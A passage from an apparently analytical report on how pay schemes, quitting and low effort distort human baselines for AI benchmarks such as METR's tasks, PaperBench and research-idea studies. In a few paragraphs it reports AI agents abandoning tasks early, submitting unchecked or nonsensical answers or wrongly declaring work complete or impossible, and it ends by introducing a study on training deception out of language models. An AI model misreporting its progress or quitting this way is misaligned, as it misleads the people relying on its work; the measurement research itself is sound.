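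In the individual rooms, sorted programmers worked 14.92 hours on average and unsorted programmers worked 6.60. In the team rooms, the averages were 11.57 and 8.97 hours. The difference may come partly from asking people what they wanted and partly from the preference itself. If half of the unsorted programmers in the individual rooms had preferred to compete alone and had worked as long as the sorted ones, their group would have averaged at least 7.46 hours, even if the rest had done nothing. The actual average was 6.60, so either fewer than 45 percent had that preference or people worked longer because they were given a choice.

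A later working paper by Boudreau and Lakhani reports the effect of the cash prize in an algorithm contest with the same room prize. Cash incentives doubled problem-solving performance, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy. Working under the preferred arrangement had an effect of about the same size. According to the summary, this second effect came entirely from longer hours, not from hidden differences in skill.

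A doubling is far larger than the effects in the laboratory, although the prize was modest. Spread over 20 people, $1,000 is $50 each, or between $3 and $8 an hour at the average hours in the individual rooms. That is much less than METR's base pay. The rooms without a prize also had some incentive, because the best program in the whole contest could win another $1,000 and a visit to a Space Shuttle launch. But with more than 1,000 contestants, the cash part of that prize averaged only about $1 each.

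Grouping contestants by skill changed performance by only 5 percent, and the benefit depended on there being a cash prize. This fits Lazear and Rosen's model of contests, in which evenly matched contestants have a stronger incentive to work only if the winner receives more than the loser.

The result carries over poorly to a fixed-time task, because TopCoder's contestants decided how many hours to work. Most had other uses for their time and received nothing for an hour that didn't lead to a prize. A RE-Bench baseliner has already agreed to spend eight hours on the task, so a bonus can't add hours. It can still change how closely they concentrate, but they could double their working time only if they would otherwise have been idle for at least half of those eight hours.

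Hours can change more on timed-to-finish tasks, because the baseliner decides when to stop trying. But a bonus that reduces idle time still has a limited effect on the recorded time. If a task needs four hours of work and the baseliner is idle for 20 percent of the recorded time, the attempt takes five hours. If a bonus halves the idle share to 10 percent, the attempt takes about 4 hours and 27 minutes, a reduction of 11 percent.

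### Code review under three contracts

*A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation* (Bershadskyy et al., 2025) tested pay schemes on a much shorter programming task. The researchers recruited 67 people, mostly in their twenties, at a University of Magdeburg laboratory in Germany. They inserted three bugs into a short Java program for sorting and searching, and each participant had to find them. Participants could submit their answers whenever they liked.

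The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three contracts designed to pay about the same on average. The first paid a fixed sum. The second imitated the motives of volunteers on open-source projects, with a large bonus for finding every bug and deductions for time spent and for each line marked as faulty. The third was based on a survey of 30 software practitioners, in which the most popular combination, chosen by seven, was a fixed salary with a bonus for company performance. It paid €25 plus about €2.50 times the average number of bugs that the other people in the session found.

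The measure of performance was the F1 score, which rewards finding bugs and penalises false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of bugs found, FP is the number of correct lines marked as faulty, and FN is the number of bugs missed. Someone who marks two lines and finds one of the three bugs scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. The averages were much lower:

| Contract | People | Average time | Average F1 score |
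|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 22 | 16 min 22 s | 0.26 |
| Bonus for finding every bug, deductions for time and marked lines | 22 | 12 min 25 s | 0.16 |
| Fixed sum plus bonus for the group's results | 23 | 20 min 39 s | 0.15 |

The researchers had predicted that people without a performance bonus would do worse. Those people did better, but none of the differences in F1 score was statistically significant. With groups of this size, only a very large effect, more than 1.16 standard deviations, could have reached significance. Peer Community In, which reviewed the study, also concludes that the results did not support the predictions. The experiment offers no evidence that bonuses improve code review, though it can't show that they harm it.

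The contracts had a clearer effect on how long people worked. People who lost money for each minute finished eight minutes sooner than those with the group bonus, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also found few of the bugs. In an unplanned analysis, people who stayed longer tended to have higher F1 scores.

Part of the difference in scores may come from what each contract rewarded. Participants on a fixed sum could mark any suspicious line without losing money, while those who faced deductions had a reason to leave doubtful lines unmarked, even if they had read the program just as carefully. Nobody earned more for a higher F1 score, and participants didn't know that the researchers would calculate it. The group bonus was a weak personal incentive because it depended on what other people found. Bershadskyy et al. suggest that social pressure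 may explain why participants with the group bonus stayed longest, since they showed some signs of greater worry and distress.

The researchers considered whether payment had reduced people's own interest in the task, which could explain the better results with a fixed sum. They thought this unlikely because participants earned an average of €23.83 for about 16 minutes' work, while student assistants at the university earned €12 an hour. They also found that people who reported more engagement tended to finish sooner. A short completion time can therefore mean either that someone cared about the task and hurried or that they gave it little attention.

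The second contract resembles METR's terms for timed-to-finish tasks, which combine a completion bonus with extra money for speed. But a METR baseliner who takes longer earns base pay for each extra hour and loses only the chance of a relative bonus. Baseliners can also usually run an automatic test to check whether a solution works before they submit it, whereas a reviewer in Magdeburg could not check how many bugs remained. Haste is therefore more likely to damage results on baseline tasks where people can't test their own work, or where the scoring program tests for faults they haven't thought of.

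Evidence from professional teams is similarly modest. Prause, Nonnen and Vinkovits (2012) used a cash prize and a published ranking to encourage an agile development team to document its code better. The scheme had less effect than they had hoped. Developers often neglect documentation, so the team probably had room to put in more effort. However, the study followed only one team and introduced the prize and the ranking together.

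### Bonuses that follow a visible score

A bonus is more likely to work when people can see how their effort changes it. In *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction*, Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022) hired online workers to give written commands to a software agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks and to report its mistakes. Workers earned a higher score, out of ten, for giving more commands, varying them and thinking of commands nobody had used before. A red, yellow or green light showed them how well they were doing.

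The researchers then lowered the base pay and added a score-linked bonus that workers could watch grow after each command. About two thirds of workers had reached the green band before the change, and nearly all did afterwards. Workers also earned more for their time and said the task had become clearer and more enjoyable.

The number of language errors the researchers collected per dollar rose by about 13 percent, a smaller gain than the change in scores suggests. Earlier changes to the instructions and the interface had tripled that number. An evaluator with confusing task instructions may therefore get more from rewriting them than from paying a larger bonus, especially since, on short tasks, METR's baseliners spent a large part of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

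This was also a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so other differences between the two periods could explain part of the improvement. The live display of earnings gave workers new information as well as a new incentive. A software fault had destroyed half of the earlier scores. The researchers had set the thresholds so that almost anyone who made an honest attempt could reach the green band. The result is good evidence that a visible bonus can discourage minimal work on an easy task, but a baseliner who is already trying may have no equally simple way to raise a research score.

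Bonuses can also change how people use AI tools, which matters for RE-Bench because its baseliners could use them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. A correct answer earns γ, an incorrect one costs β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the system and the person are right, the person earns most by accepting the system's answer whenever:

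P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Someone who can accept advice instead of working out an answer may give up some accuracy to avoid the effort. If avoiding the effort is worth one sixth of the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer, someone who would be right 80 percent of the time should accept advice that is right only 64 percent of the time. Raising the reward for a correct answer reduces the accuracy they are willing to give up. In this model, a baseliner on flat pay has a reason to submit an AI assistant's first working draft, and a score-linked bonus gives them a reason to improve it.

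Holstein and colleagues tested a different remedy, a bonus for correct answers that people worked out themselves. They asked 180 participants to identify objects in 30 distorted images with AI advice, and capped payment at £1.80 in every group. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. A second earned three pence for each correct answer, plus three more if they had solved the image independently. A third earned the same three pence, plus six more for each correct answer they reached independently on images where the AI system had low confidence.

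The bonus for selected images reduced excessive reliance on AI advice and improved the final decisions. The bonus for every image led people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra payment, because it also rewarded them for ignoring the AI when its answer was more likely to be right. Each decision took seconds and had one correct answer, whereas a baseliner can combine their own ideas with an assistant's suggestions throughout the day. The experiment still shows that money can increase independent effort and make results worse.

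How an employer divides a prize can affect what people attempt. In a field experiment with a large life sciences company, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) compared giving all the prize money to the winner with sharing the same amount among the ten best entries. The single prize produced significantly more novel innovations without reducing average output, and teams produced more under it. This supports the prediction that a bonus for only the highest score encourages people to try riskier approaches. It is also some evidence that such attempts need not lower the average, though the contestants were looking for new ideas, not trying to reach a known target within a day.

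### Eight-hour research tasks

None of these experiments varied the pay of baseliners on machine-learning research tasks, and no published study appears to have done so. It is therefore unknown how much a $400 bonus improves the result of a skilled engineer who already earns $800 for the day. The TopCoder contest involved skilled programmers on an open-ended problem, but most of them had no guaranteed pay and could stop after an hour. The laboratory experiments guaranteed participants some money, but their tasks were too short for much boredom or exhaustion to develop.

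A longer task could make pay either more or less important. Curiosity or politeness towards the experimenter may be enough to keep people concentrating for fifteen minutes without a bonus. After six hours those motives may have weakened, and a bonus could have an effect that no short experiment would detect. But by then a baseliner may also be too tired to work well for any amount of money, or may have tried every approach they know.

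The effect of higher pay probably also differs between tasks. In the RE-Bench task about running totals on a graphics processor, a programmer can measure the running time, change one part of the program and measure again. Each small improvement raises the score, so another hour of careful work has a good chance of helping. Repairing a language model with a scrambled table of word representations may depend more on finding the right approach. Someone who hasn't thought of it could respond to higher pay by spending an afternoon adjusting a method that will never work, much as participants in some of the older experiments tried harder at a puzzle without finding the answer.

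Baseliners also take part for different reasons than the people in these experiments. Camerer and Hogarth point out that volunteers for experiments tend to enjoy mental effort, so money can increase their effort less. Some METR contractors presumably apply because the problems interest them, and others because $100 an hour is good pay. The TopCoder results suggest that such preferences can matter as much as a cash prize, so two groups of baseliners with the same skills and the same contract could produce different baselines. An evaluator could measure the effect of pay directly by randomly assigning different bonuses to baseliners on the same task.

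## Early quitting and dropout

Pay also affects which attempts a human baseline contains. Suppose an evaluator offers ten engineers $100 an hour to attempt five tasks each. Two decline because they earn more elsewhere. One completes two tasks, then leaves the study for a new job. The other seven attempt all five tasks but give up early on nine of their 35 attempts. The evaluator ends up with 28 complete attempts instead of the 50 hoped for.

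The nine early quits probably came from people who were making slow progress or expected to earn more on another task. The evaluator still knows who they were, how long they worked and how far they got. With attrition, the evaluator loses all of a person's later tasks but can still compare their first results with everyone else's. With non-enrolment, the decision not to join, the evaluator has no results to compare, and so cannot tell whether the two engineers who declined would have been the fastest of the ten or the slowest.

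### METR's attempts and successes

Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, but they give three different totals for the number of attempts:

| Total attempts | Where the figure appears | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 558 | Main text, for HCAST and RE-Bench | 51 percent |
| About 460 | Description of the HCAST baselines | 62 percent |
| 454 | Appendix to the earlier version, for HCAST and RE-Bench | 63 percent |

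The later version of the paper still gives the number of attempts as both 558 and about 460. The larger figure fits the paper's total of "over 800" better, since adding the 249 attempts at very short tasks makes 807. The gap of about 100 might consist of RE-Bench attempts, but then 454 should not cover both collections, and the number of successes should probably change too. The success rate is therefore uncertain by about 12 percentage points.

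The three totals don't separate early quits from other unsuccessful attempts. Some baseliners presumably worked to the end and missed the target, and METR also discarded attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

METR's employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95 percent) at the very short tasks. These tasks take seconds, too short for anyone to get bored, and the team had already removed five tasks that more than one person failed. On the longer HCAST tasks, the success rate was often below 50 percent.

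Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for AI systems. The result was about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The team considers this artificially low because many failures seemed to result from the way METR paid people. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of quitting, though, since some baseliners also lacked the expertise for the tasks they attempted.

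### Why METR's pay rewarded giving up

According to Kwa and colleagues, the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move to a task with higher expected earnings. The earlier calculation from METR's recruiting notice also shows that leaving a task can pay more than finishing it. METR also directly encouraged baseliners to give up on tasks they might not complete in a reasonable time.

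METR accepted early quitting because it wanted as many successful runs as possible. It calculates the length of an HCAST task from the times of successful runs alone, so hours spent on a failed attempt add nothing to the estimate. For example, if ten people each worked eight hours on a task and four succeeded, METR would pay for 80 hours, or 20 per success. If the six who failed had instead quit after two hours, METR would pay for 44 hours, or 11 per success.

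The arrangement can save money even when it drives away people who would have succeeded. If two of those four also leave after two hours, METR gets two successes for 32 hours, or 16 hours per success, still fewer than 20. But the recorded success rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, even though nobody's ability has changed.

Kwa and colleagues give a practical and a principled reason for using only successful runs. The practical reason is that estimating how the chance of success on each task rises with the time allowed would have required more attempts than they could easily collect. The principled reason is that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI systems. Some lacked the expertise for a task, and others stopped for unclear reasons, possibly because they were interrupted or got bored.

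The second reason is only partly convincing, because AI agents abandon tasks too. The team classified half of 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 model as premature abandonment, in which the agent submitted a nonsensical answer or an unchecked solution partway through. It put 8 of 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 in the same category. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, which may explain the higher share. The causes differ from those in humans, since an agent doesn't leave to earn more on another task.

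An unfinished attempt can still contain information about how long a task takes. Suppose one person finishes in two hours, another finishes in three, and a third gives up after four. METR's method uses only the two successes, giving a geometric mean of about 2.4 hours. But the third person would have needed more than four hours, so the geometric mean for all three must be more than about 2.9 hours.

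Statisticians use this kind of partial information in survival analysis, which was first developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors writes that survival analysis would increase the measured lengths of tasks. The author defends leaving out failed attempts, arguing that they often failed for irrelevant reasons.

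Survival analysis would not fully correct for the bias from METR's incentives, because its standard methods assume that people stop for reasons unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. METR's baseliners had most reason to stop when they expected a task to take much longer, so the corrected time estimates would probably still be too short. Someone who leaves after ten minutes for a better-paid task also provides almost no information about a task that takes several hours.

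### What recordings show about motive

METR's reviewers noticed that some baseliners gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. Kwa and colleagues say they don't know how this affects the distribution of completion times for successful attempts.

A screen recording shows how many approaches a person tried, whether they read the last error message and whether they tested their answer before submitting it. A viewer can therefore tell a quick guess from a serious attempt that failed. The audio may reveal an interruption, such as a phone call. But if someone stops in the third hour after a failed test, the recording usually won't show whether they were tired, had a meeting, expected to earn more on another task or wrongly believed their method could never work. This is why the team could mention boredom and interruptions only as possibilities.

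The claim that a task seemed within someone's abilities is also a reviewer's judgement. METR had confirmed that every task was possible by having at least one person complete it, so a reviewer could know that a solution existed and might recognise that a baseliner was close to it. Baseliners didn't have that knowledge when they decided to quit, so what looks like a lack of persistence on the recording may have been a reasonable guess at the time.

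Comparing many attempts would reveal more about why people quit than watching one closely. If people quit to earn more on another task, they should quit more often when METR has other tasks to offer. Boredom and fatigue should depend mainly on the task and the hours already worked. Kwa and colleagues' totals don't show how many contractors left, because they count attempts, not people. The 558 attempts could come from a stable group of contractors or from a larger group whose members mostly left after a task or two.

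Contractors who rarely earn bonuses have more reason to quit, so the later baselines in a long project may come from faster people, on average, than the early ones.

### Long tasks with few measured times

Quitting matters most on long tasks, because people have more hours in which to lose interest and more to gain by moving on. METR also has the least data on these tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) described a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, while the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five:

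| | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Share measured | 43 percent | 16 percent |

If the five include RE-Bench tasks, which have a fixed length of eight hours, then people have timed even fewer long tasks to completion.

METR relies on estimates for the other 26 long tasks. Kwa and colleagues based such estimates partly on test runs that didn't follow the baseline rules and partly on similar tasks with successful baselines. Early quitting can therefore affect the estimate for a task that no baseliner has attempted. If only the fastest people finished the similar task, its measured time will be short, and so will an estimate based on it.

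Measurements are missing partly because baseliners quit and partly because long baselines are expensive. At $100 an hour, one full attempt at a 16-hour task costs $1,600 before bonuses. If 40 percent of baseliners succeed and everyone works for the full time, each success costs $4,000. According to METR's note, the team did the least work it could to establish a robust result, because both writing tasks and measuring human times were very expensive.

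The same author argues that the missing times hardly affect the long-run trend in AI time horizons, because random errors in the human times made little difference when the team tested them and the tasks' lengths range over a factor of roughly 10,000. But the note also reports a concern from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR has consistently overestimated or underestimated the length of long tasks, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Widespread quitting could cause such a bias, because it shortens the measured times of hard tasks more than those of easy ones.

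METR will need baselines for still longer tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and the best AI systems had already nearly exhausted the January set. METR's evidence about quitting comes mostly from people who worked for a day at most. The rate could be much higher on a 40-hour task, which requires a contractor to return to the same problem every day for a full working week.

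### PhD researchers in PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) includes a human baseline in which people worked for longer. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch and running the experiments. It contains 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. A detailed marking scheme, written with help from each paper's authors, gives partial credit for correct code, successful runs and matching results.

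For the human baseline, the team recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Applicants had to pass a CV review and a technical test. The team chose four papers and collected three separate attempts at each, for a total of 12. Participants received the papers they felt most confident about replicating and could use AI assistants.

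Starace and colleagues don't mention payment where they describe the baseline. The rate of $100 an hour elsewhere in the paper is a hypothetical figure for the cost of having an expert mark a submission. They thank eight participants by name, so some may have worked for recognition or out of interest as well as for money.

Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and recorded their hours on a timesheet. After the first week, the team marked all the attempts and continued only the best of the three for each paper. The study's design therefore ended eight of the 12 attempts, whether or not those participants wanted to go on. Of the four that continued, three reached 48 hours and one ended at 24 hours. The team left the shorter attempt out of its main comparison and didn't say why it ended early, so it is unclear whether the participant gave up, ran out of time or had done as much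 as they could.

| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Started | 12 |
| Continued after the first week | 4 |
| Reached 48 hours | 3 |

The 48 hours overstate how long people worked and are a poor measure of effort, because the timesheets include time when experiments ran unattended. A participant who started a ten-hour training run before bed would have added ten hours to the total. Counting that time makes sense for comparing progress with an AI agent, which also has to wait for experiments.

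Continuing only the best attempt saves money without relying on people to judge their own chances. It also prevents someone from leaving a promising attempt for better-paid work in the same study. But human scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because participants were still reading the paper, so by choosing after one week the team may have stopped a careful starter who would have had the best attempt after four. If OpenAI paid by the hour and told participants about the rule, the chance of three more weeks' paid work would also have given them an incentive to score well in the first week.

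On the three papers with 48-hour attempts, the human participants scored 41.4 percent on average and o1 scored 26.6 percent. The AI agent earned most of its score in the first hour, and people overtook it only after about 24 hours. The outcome therefore depended on people's willingness to keep working on one paper for several weeks. A study with many early quits would have had few results from the period in which people did best.

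With the first version of PaperBench's agent software, every AI model except Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet often ended its run before the 12-hour limit, typically with a message that the work was complete or that a problem was impossible. The PaperBench team then removed the option to finish early and rewrote the prompts to encourage work in small steps. The average score over all 20 papers rose from 13.2 to 24.4 percent for o1 but fell from 21.0 to 16.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Evaluators cannot force human baseliners to use all their time in this way, because people are free to leave.

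### People who never enrol

METR encountered non-enrolment in a different kind of study, which tested whether AI tools make experienced programmers faster. Open-source developers working on their own projects submitted each task to METR before starting it. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on that task, and the developers recorded how long it took. The tasks done without AI provide a kind of human baseline, although the developers chose the work themselves and already knew the code.

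In its first experiment, in early 2025, METR paid developers $150 an hour and found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools and pay of $50 an hour. Ten developers from the first experiment and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) announced in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part. Many no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even when they were paid and could choose the tasks.

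In METR's surveys, 30 to 50 percent of participating developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Pay could affect the decision in that example. If the developer submits the task, it has an even chance of taking 2 or 20 hours, an average of 11. At the new rate of $50 an hour, the expected payment is $550. The developer would have spent two hours on the task anyway, so joining the experiment adds an average of nine hours of work, for about $61 each. At the old rate of $150, the developer would earn about $183 for each extra hour. A developer who values an hour at $100 would therefore submit the task at the old rate but withhold it at the new one.

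If a task needs 10 hours with AI and 12 without, the expected payment at $50 an hour is again $550, but the expected loss is only one extra hour of work, so almost anyone would submit it. In this calculation, developers offered a low rate withhold the tasks on which AI helps most and submit the others. The calculation assumes that METR pays for every recorded hour and that developers mind only the lost time; someone who dislikes working without AI would want more pay.

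Some developers also submitted tasks but left some unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR considered this less serious than the missing developers and tasks, but each unfinished task can bias the comparison more than a withheld one. Developers withhold a task before METR decides whether to allow AI on it, so the two groups of remaining tasks are still comparable. But if developers drop only the hardest tasks from the group without AI, that group becomes easier than the other, and unaided work looks faster than it is.

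With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones people expected AI to help most. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of 20 percent after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, but its author deliberately used assumptions that favoured a high figure and doesn't present it as a best guess.

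METR can't tell how much of the problem came from lower pay, because the rate fell by two thirds while AI tools were improving and many developers were getting used to them. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut probably contributed. Developers may be more comfortable telling a researcher that they like AI than that $50 an hour is too little, so their answers could understate the effect of money. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It may also return to giving everyone a fixed task, which would stop people from withholding tasks but not from declining to join.

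Evaluators who recruit baseliners for machine-learning research can expect similar difficulties if they forbid AI tools. As engineers depend more on these tools in their daily work, evaluators may have to pay more for an unaided baseline, and the people who volunteer may be less typical of the profession.

Low pay can also deter the most skilled people, even when the rules allow AI. In the earlier version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 working hours. That is well above the base pay in METR's recruiting notice, and applicants can't count on winning the bonuses. According to METR's January note, top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would probably finish the tasks faster than the baseliners did. Many of them already have well-paid, interesting work, so they are also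 among the least likely to answer the notice.

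## People who finish but do less than their best

A baseliner can finish a task, follow every rule and still submit work well below what they could have produced. Early quitting and attrition leave gaps in an evaluator's records, but such an attempt counts as complete, and the evaluator averages its score with the others.

A person's shortfall is the difference between the result they submitted and the best result they could have reached with the same time, tools and instructions. A better result that would have taken another week doesn't count towards the shortfall, because they weren't given that time.

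A target score makes the problem easier to notice. On the task that requires a thirtyfold speed-up of a trading program, a baseliner who stops at a twentyfold speed-up fails, and one who works slowly has a longer completion time. On a fixed-time task with automatic scoring, the evaluator can compare a score with those of other baseliners and with the best known solution. Open-ended research often has neither a target nor a best known answer, and expert judges disagree about quality, so they may not notice when a baseliner submits a competent, complete research proposal but had better ideas.

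### Research ideas from 49 researchers

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked natural language processing researchers to compete with an AI agent at proposing research projects. The 49 participants were mostly PhD students and had written 12 papers on average. Each chose one of seven topics, such as reducing factual errors, and had ten days to write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. They promised not to use AI tools.

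Each participant received $300 for a proposal, and the five proposals with the best review scores earned a relative bonus of $1,000 each.

Participants spent 5.5 hours on average, which works out at about $55 an hour before any bonus. Because the fee was flat, those who took longer earned less per hour. The quickest participant spent two hours, earning $150 an hour, and the slowest spent 15 hours, earning $20 an hour. Only the bonus could reward extra work, and with five prizes for 49 people, the average chance of winning was about 10 percent. For an extra hour to be worthwhile to someone who valued their time at $55 an hour, it would have had to raise that chance by 5.5 percentage points, to more than 15 percent.

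The reviews were probably too inconsistent for an hour's work to have such an effect. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In Lazear and Rosen's model of contests, a given prize motivates less effort when luck has more influence on the result.

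The AI agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, then expanded these into proposals and ranked them. Another language model rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who or what had produced them.

The reviewers rated novelty on a scale from 1 to 10. Human ideas averaged 4.84, the agent's top-ranked ideas 5.64, and a third group, which one of the researchers picked by hand from the agent's proposals, 5.81. Both differences from the human ideas were statistically significant, including when the team first averaged the reviews of each idea. The agent's top-ranked ideas and the human ideas did not differ significantly in feasibility or overall quality.

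### Low effort, lack of time or modesty

After the study, Si and colleagues asked participants how their proposal compared with ideas they had previously worked on. On average, participants placed it in the top 43 percent. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and the other 12 had it before the study. The team concluded that the proposals were probably typical of these researchers' ideas, not their best.

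A simple model shows how little selection that ranking implies. Suppose a researcher thinks of n ideas, each equally likely to fall anywhere in their usual range, and submits the best one. Its expected position from the top is:

1 / (n + 1)

A single idea ranks at the top 50 percent on average, the best of two at the top 33 percent, and the best of ten at the top 9 percent. The reported 43 percent is between the figures for one idea and two. By contrast, the agent's proposals were the top few of about 200 on each topic, although the agent was not a reliable judge of which were best.

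The model probably underestimates the quality of the proposals. Participants compared them with ideas they had worked on, and researchers usually drop their weaker ideas before that stage. An idea in the middle of that group may be well above the middle of all the ideas the person has had.

Low effort can explain part of the result. Participants spent little more than half an hour a day over the ten days, much less than many researchers spend choosing their own projects. But few seem to have written just anything to collect the fee. The proposals averaged about 900 words and included a step-by-step experiment plan. The team rejected only one of the 50 it received, a close paraphrase of an existing paper's abstract.

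Lack of time is harder to separate from low effort. Nearly everyone could have found more than 5.5 hours in ten days, but good ideas may need weeks of reading, conversation and small experiments, which a few more hours at a desk can't replace. If the deadline was the main problem, the 12 people who already had an idea should have ranked theirs higher than the other 37 did. The average of 43 percent combines both groups, so it doesn't show whether they did.

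Participants may have ranked their ideas low out of modesty, even if the ideas were good. They may also have found it hard to compare an untested proposal with a past project that had months of improvements and perhaps a published result. Some may instead have ranked their ideas too high, since they had nothing to lose by doing so.

Some participants may have kept their best ideas for themselves. Si and colleagues planned to have other researchers carry out the proposals, and the idea writers agreed that those researchers could take ownership of the resulting projects. A PhD student with an excellent unpublished idea had good reason to save it for their own paper rather than sell it for $300 and a small chance of $1,000. They could still work hard on their second-best idea, so no one could tell from their hours or the quality of their writing that they had held back a better one.

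Participants may also have aimed for something other than novelty. Reviewers' overall scores closely followed their scores for novelty and excitement and had almost no relation to feasibility. Some reviewers described human ideas as likely to work but unlikely to be groundbreaking. A researcher who carefully designed a modest project that a student could finish in two months would have earned a low novelty score for reasons unrelated to effort.

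Participants most likely made an honest but brief attempt and submitted one of the first good ideas they had. The survey didn't measure how much better their best ideas would have been. AI ideas scored 0.76 points higher than human ideas on novelty, or 0.6 standard deviations of the human ideas' scores. If each person's ideas vary as much as the 49 proposals did, and people's own rankings match the order of novelty, then as a rough estimate they would have closed the gap by submitting ideas from around the top 22 percent of their past work. Some of the variation in scores comes from differences between reviewers, so each person's ideas probably vary less than this assumes, and people would probably have had to choose from an even smaller top share.

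Si and colleagues planned to address the objection that participants may not have submitted their best ideas by comparing AI ideas with papers accepted at EMNLP 2024, a leading conference in the field. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also uses published papers as the human reference, to test whether the range of AI ideas resembles the range that researchers pursue. Researchers who publish papers have careers at stake, which largely removes the problem of weak incentives. But they also abandon their failed ideas and improve the rest over months, so published papers represent their successes more than their typical ideas. An AI system's ideas could be worse than those in published papers and still match what an expert produces in an afternoon.

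### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up study, recruited researchers to turn 43 of the proposals into finished projects, 19 from people and 24 from the AI agent. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random proposal from one of them, without learning whether a person or the AI agent had written it. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could improve details such as the choice of dataset but could not change the proposed method.

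Participants earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and the team covered computing costs. They worked 103 hours on average, so average pay was about $2,660, or $26 an hour. This is less than half the average hourly rate for writing the ideas, but the work took almost 20 times as long. Participants were paid by the hour for the extra time and could develop the projects into their own publications, which several did. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, and all but one of the others left for personal reasons.

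A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas before and after the work:

| | Human ideas, proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposed | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
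| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The human ideas' lead as finished projects is less certain, because it was not statistically significant on any measure when Si and colleagues treated each idea as one observation.

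Much of the AI ideas' early lead therefore came from qualities that reviewers liked in a proposal but that disappeared when the ideas were tested. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see its results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The first study's $1,000 bonus thus rewarded ideas that scored well as proposals, and Si and colleagues found that those scores were mostly a poor guide to the scores given after the experiments.

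The follow-up used the same human ideas as the first study, so it doesn't solve the effort problem. If participants had held back their best ideas, including them might have narrowed the AI lead at the proposal stage and widened the human lead at the end. The reversal shows that even ordinary human ideas held up better than the AI ideas, but it doesn't show how good the researchers' best ideas would have been.

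The people carrying out the projects could also have done less than their best. Their pay depended on hours and completion, so a stronger paper earned them nothing extra from the study. Those with AI ideas worked 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those with human ideas. The projects based on AI ideas may have needed less work, or people may have lost interest in weaker projects, in which case lower effort could explain part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. However, reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for how faithfully they followed the original idea. Si and colleagues attribute the difference in hours to the small sample.

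### Twenty-eight alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared AI agents with people at designing ways to train undesirable behaviour out of small language models. One example is deception, in which a model under pressure states something that contradicts its own belief. Other researchers had already built tests for these behaviours, so the team could measure the results without relying on reviewers' opinions.

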